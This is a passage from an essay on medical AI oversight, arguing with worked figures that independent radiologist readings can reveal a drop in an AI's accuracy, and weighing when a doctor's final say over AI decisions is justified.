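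The most persuasive reply is that people can detect when the AI fails. Suppose the AI is normally right in 95% of cases, but a change to the scanner lowers this to 75%. A radiologist who is right in 80% of cases on her own, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it in 23% of cases before the change and 35% after. Over 400 cases, she would disagree about 140 times instead of 92, far more than chance would explain. If she usually copied the AI, disagreements would rise much less and the failure could go unnoticed.

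This reply supports independent first judgements more directly than it supports a human final say. A hospital could let the AI decide every case and have radiologists read one in ten without seeing its answer. This would save most of the radiologists' time, but collecting the same 400 comparisons would take 4,000 patients. By then the fault would have caused about 800 extra wrong answers, compared with 80 if radiologists had read every case. The amount of independent reading a hospital needs therefore depends on how likely a sudden failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether other checks would reveal it sooner.

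Giving a doctor the final say is easiest to defend when she regularly has information the AI lacks, when the choice depends on what the patient wants, or when the hospital hasn't yet tested the system on its own patients. It is hardest to defend for a narrow question that a closely monitored AI answers better than the available professionals. If a hospital automates such a decision, it should say so and accept responsibility for the errors, rather than ask a doctor to sign off on answers she has no real chance to judge.
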